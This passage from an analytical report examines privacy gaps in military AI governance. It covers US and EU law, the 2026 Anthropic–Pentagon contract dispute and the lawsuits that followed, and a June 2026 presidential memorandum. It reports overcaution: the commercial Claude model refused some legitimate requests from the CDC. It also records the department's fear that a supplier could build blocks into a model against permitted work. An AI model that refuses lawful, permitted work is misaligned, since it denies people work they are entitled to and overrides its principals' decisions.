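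The American principles already address some privacy harms. The security requirement covers the theft of surveillance video, and the traceability principle requires auditable data sources. Governability requires the team to be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, which would include the hypothetical detector collecting images of a town because its height limit had failed.

The principles do not cover deliberate surveillance. A commander could order a drone to watch a peaceful village for a year, and the drone could do exactly as intended while being reliable, secure, traceable and easy to switch off. A privacy principle would add the most in such cases, if it made the commander show that the surveillance was necessary and no more extensive than the task required.

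### Whether existing law fills the gap

Defenders of the American text can reply that privacy law binds the department anyway. At home, the Fourth Amendment restricts unreasonable searches, the Privacy Act of 1974 regulates federal records about individuals, and a separate statute covers foreign intelligence surveillance. The department's Manual 5240.01 limits how its intelligence units collect, keep and share information about "US persons", who include citizens and permanent residents. These rules are much more detailed than a one-sentence principle could be, and breaking some of them has legal consequences.

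Much surveillance may fall outside existing legal protections. According to ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), a court filing by two civil liberties groups, no federal statute stops agencies from buying data about Americans that they would otherwise need a warrant or court order to obtain. The groups also argue that intelligence agencies interpret constitutional protection for publicly available data narrowly, and that enforcement is weak. They were supporting one side in a lawsuit, so they had reason to present the law as inadequate.

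One of the cited documents supports the point about purchases. In January 2021, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it bought phone location data. It did not think it needed a warrant, despite a 2018 Supreme Court ruling that the police generally need one to get location records from a phone company. The agency also said staff needed special permission to search the U.S. portion of the data, and had received it five times in two and a half years. The agency had set this limit itself and could change it.

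AI makes this gap more important. In the past, agencies could make only limited use of data they had lawfully bought, because a few analysts can't follow millions of phones by hand. A model that combined location, purchase and social media records could do most of the analysis without anyone breaking a law.

Another reply is that human rights law continues to apply in war. The International Court of Justice confirmed in 1996 that the protection of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights does not cease in wartime, except where states lawfully suspend parts of it. But states can suspend the right to privacy in an emergency, and even in peacetime the covenant forbids only "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with it. Some wartime surveillance also protects civilians, as when operators use a drone to check that no family is on a road before a strike. A principle that treated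 all such surveillance as a violation could make attacks more dangerous for civilians.

Secrecy makes notice and consent impossible, since an army can't ask an enemy driver for permission to film a truck, but only part of data protection depends on them. In their first list of concerns, Anand and Deng defined data protection by informed consent, "if appropriate". Their final definition drops consent and concerns whether the collection, use and disposal of personal data respect the relevant rules.

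Most of those rules can be followed in secret, without telling the people photographed. The hypothetical drone could blur faces and number plates before storing an image, and the unit could require a senior officer's approval to search for a named person. An inspector with the right clearance could check the deletion records. These measures would make the images less useful for other intelligence work, which is probably a bigger obstacle than secrecy.

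### Protections that stop at the border or exempt defence

Where a person lives often determines which of these protections apply.

| Protection | Whom or what it covers | Main limit for military AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment | People in the United States and Americans abroad | Generally doesn't protect foreigners abroad |
| Privacy Act | US citizens and permanent residents | Agencies can exempt some classified records |
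| Manual 5240.01 | Information about US persons held by defence intelligence units | Gives foreign civilians little protection |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Personal data that organisations in the EU handle | Allows restrictions for defence and doesn't apply to some national security work |
| EU AI Act | AI systems sold or used in the EU | Excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes |
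| International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | People under a state's jurisdiction | The United States denies that it applies outside its territory |

Afina and Grand-Clément point out in the CIGI paper that governments may restrict GDPR rights for defence only if the restriction is necessary and proportionate, so each use needs its own justification. This is true of activities the GDPR covers, but the regulation doesn't apply to activities outside the scope of EU law, such as national security. A defence ministry's payroll software would probably have to meet this test, but its targeting software might not.

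The AI Act's exclusion depends on how people use a system. If a European army used the hypothetical detector only on military drones, the Act would not apply. If the police later borrowed it to watch a demonstration, that would be law enforcement and would come under the Act. The developer might then have to produce records that nobody had kept while the system was purely military.

British law exempts defence work from some data protection rules where defence purposes require it. European human rights law may protect people abroad somewhat more than American law does. In 2023, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that two people outside Britain could bring privacy claims over communications that British agencies might have intercepted in Britain. It isn't clear whether the same reasoning would cover drone video that analysts in Britain watched.

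If American, British and German units each flew the hypothetical detector over the same foreign village, the villagers' privacy would be affected in the same way, but their legal protection would depend on whose drone was overhead. A shared NATO principle could set a minimum standard for all three. This uneven protection is a better argument for a privacy principle than the claim that existing law ignores privacy, because the law does protect privacy, but mostly for people at home, while armed forces mostly operate abroad.

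### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A 2026 dispute over Anthropic's contracts tested whether "existing law applies" is a sufficient answer to domestic privacy concerns. American defence and intelligence agencies were already using Anthropic's model, Claude, under terms that allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The terms always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. During this period, the defence department's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

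In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. From December to March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Under Secretary Emil Michael.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic gave a legal and a technical reason for keeping the surveillance limit. The legal reason was that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance of Americans that lawmakers had not foreseen. The technical reason was that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The governability principle addresses unintended consequences of this kind, so the company was partly asking the department to apply its own policy.

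The department replied that the limit was unnecessary. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal". If both sides had meant the same thing by mass surveillance, the department could have accepted the limit without giving anything up.

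One likely reason it didn't is that the department wanted to keep control. At a meeting on 24 February, Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold "veto power" over the department. Another possible reason is that mass surveillance has no agreed definition. Anthropic might consider it mass surveillance to buy the location records of millions of Americans and search them with AI, while the department might consider this a lawful use of commercial data. The public record does not establish that the department planned to do this with Claude.

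Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. On 26 February Amodei said the company could not "in good conscience" agree. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. The department kept negotiating after the announcement and told Anthropic that "we are very close here".

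Anthropic's limit was a weak safeguard in practice. It existed only in the contract. The company could not enforce it technically or see how the department used Claude, so it could not have told an assessor whether anyone had broken the rule. The limit also protected only Americans.

### The litigation so far

Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the appeals court in Washington that the government made two designations under different laws, so the company challenged them in separate courts. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* tracks the Washington case.

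| Date in 2026 | Court | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | California and Washington | Anthropic files both cases |
| 26 March | California | Judge temporarily blocks the first designation |
| 8 April | Washington | Judges refuse to suspend the second designation |
| 27 August | California | Final ruling mostly in Anthropic's favour |
| 25 September | Washington | Judges uphold the second designation by two votes to one |
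| 13 October | Washington | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |
| 18 November | Washington | Government opposes a rehearing |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising its views and had denied it a fair process before acting. She also found that the first designation violated the law it was based on. She ruled for the government on one constitutional claim and on claims against certain agencies. The ruling protects a supplier's freedom to argue publicly for privacy limits, but the department doesn't have to accept them, because it can still choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

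The Washington judges treated the same refusal differently. Their April order, published in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), called it the "impetus" for the second designation. In September, the majority accepted the department's fear that Anthropic might change Claude's design to block work the department considered necessary and permitted by contract. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, because the law before them did not require a bad motive.

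That fear has some basis. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency, used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Judge Lin found no evidence of malice or even negligence, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Still, the incident shows how a restriction built into a model can block legitimate government work, which a purely contractual limit can't do.

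The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a reprinted news report. The disagreement matters for privacy safeguards in general because, on the majority's view, a supplier that openly built a surveillance limit into its model could become a security risk by doing so. On Henderson's view, the department could refuse to buy the model but could not blacklist the company under this law.

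In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to rehear the case because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports the government's argument that the case raises no legal questions broad enough to justify a rehearing. Neither ruling depended on whether AI-assisted mass surveillance of Americans would be lawful, so a rehearing might leave that question open too.

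### Privacy in the June 2026 memorandum

The White House put privacy under accountability in its presidential memorandum of June 2026. National security bodies may not develop or use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". Their use of AI must always be consistent with civil liberties and with the laws and regulations that protect American citizens' privacy. Commanders and agency heads are responsible for meeting these obligations "at every level of command".

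This improves on the Pentagon's 2020 principles by naming privacy and making specific people accountable for it. For example, an assessor could ask the commander of a drone unit how they had checked that the unit's surveillance was lawful, and the commander could not answer that only the legal office was responsible.

The ban on unlawful surveillance mostly repeats existing law. The word "unauthorized" adds a little, because it would cover an analyst who used an approved tool to look up a neighbour. But if the civil liberties groups are right that the law allows the government to buy location data and search it with AI, the ban would not cover an approved programme that did so. The White House also specified that the memorandum creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a person harmed by surveillance would have to sue under another law.

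The memorandum is inconsistent about whom it protects. Its ban on unlawful surveillance isn't limited by nationality, but its privacy clause mentions only citizens. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes even the surveillance ban as protecting "the American people". *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, objects that constitutional and privacy protections also cover noncitizens who count as US persons. A memorandum can't remove those rights, but officials who rewrite their agencies' rules to match it might overlook them.

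The memorandum replaced President Biden's 2024 policy, and the biggest change may be the loss of the framework that came with it. That framework prohibited certain uses of AI, identified high-impact uses that needed extra scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk. One prohibited use was tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. An assessor could check a project against the prohibited uses and find a clear breach. The memorandum contains only the general duty, and EPIC criticises it for giving agencies little information on how to fulfil that duty.

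The White House ordered a new policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days, which could restore some of the detail. The policy is to include reporting requirements and be as consistent as appropriate with the civilian government's AI rules. Its quality will matter more for privacy than the general wording above it. It would be most useful if it covered data that agencies buy and limited how long they may keep monitoring logs.

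The memorandum also makes it harder for suppliers to protect privacy. Because it bars suppliers from disabling military AI, a supplier could not build in a block on surveillance that the supplier controlled. The department's "any lawful use" policy also rules out a contractual limit like Anthropic's. If the invented detector's approval excluded identifying people, as its specification does, the department would have to impose and enforce that limit on itself.
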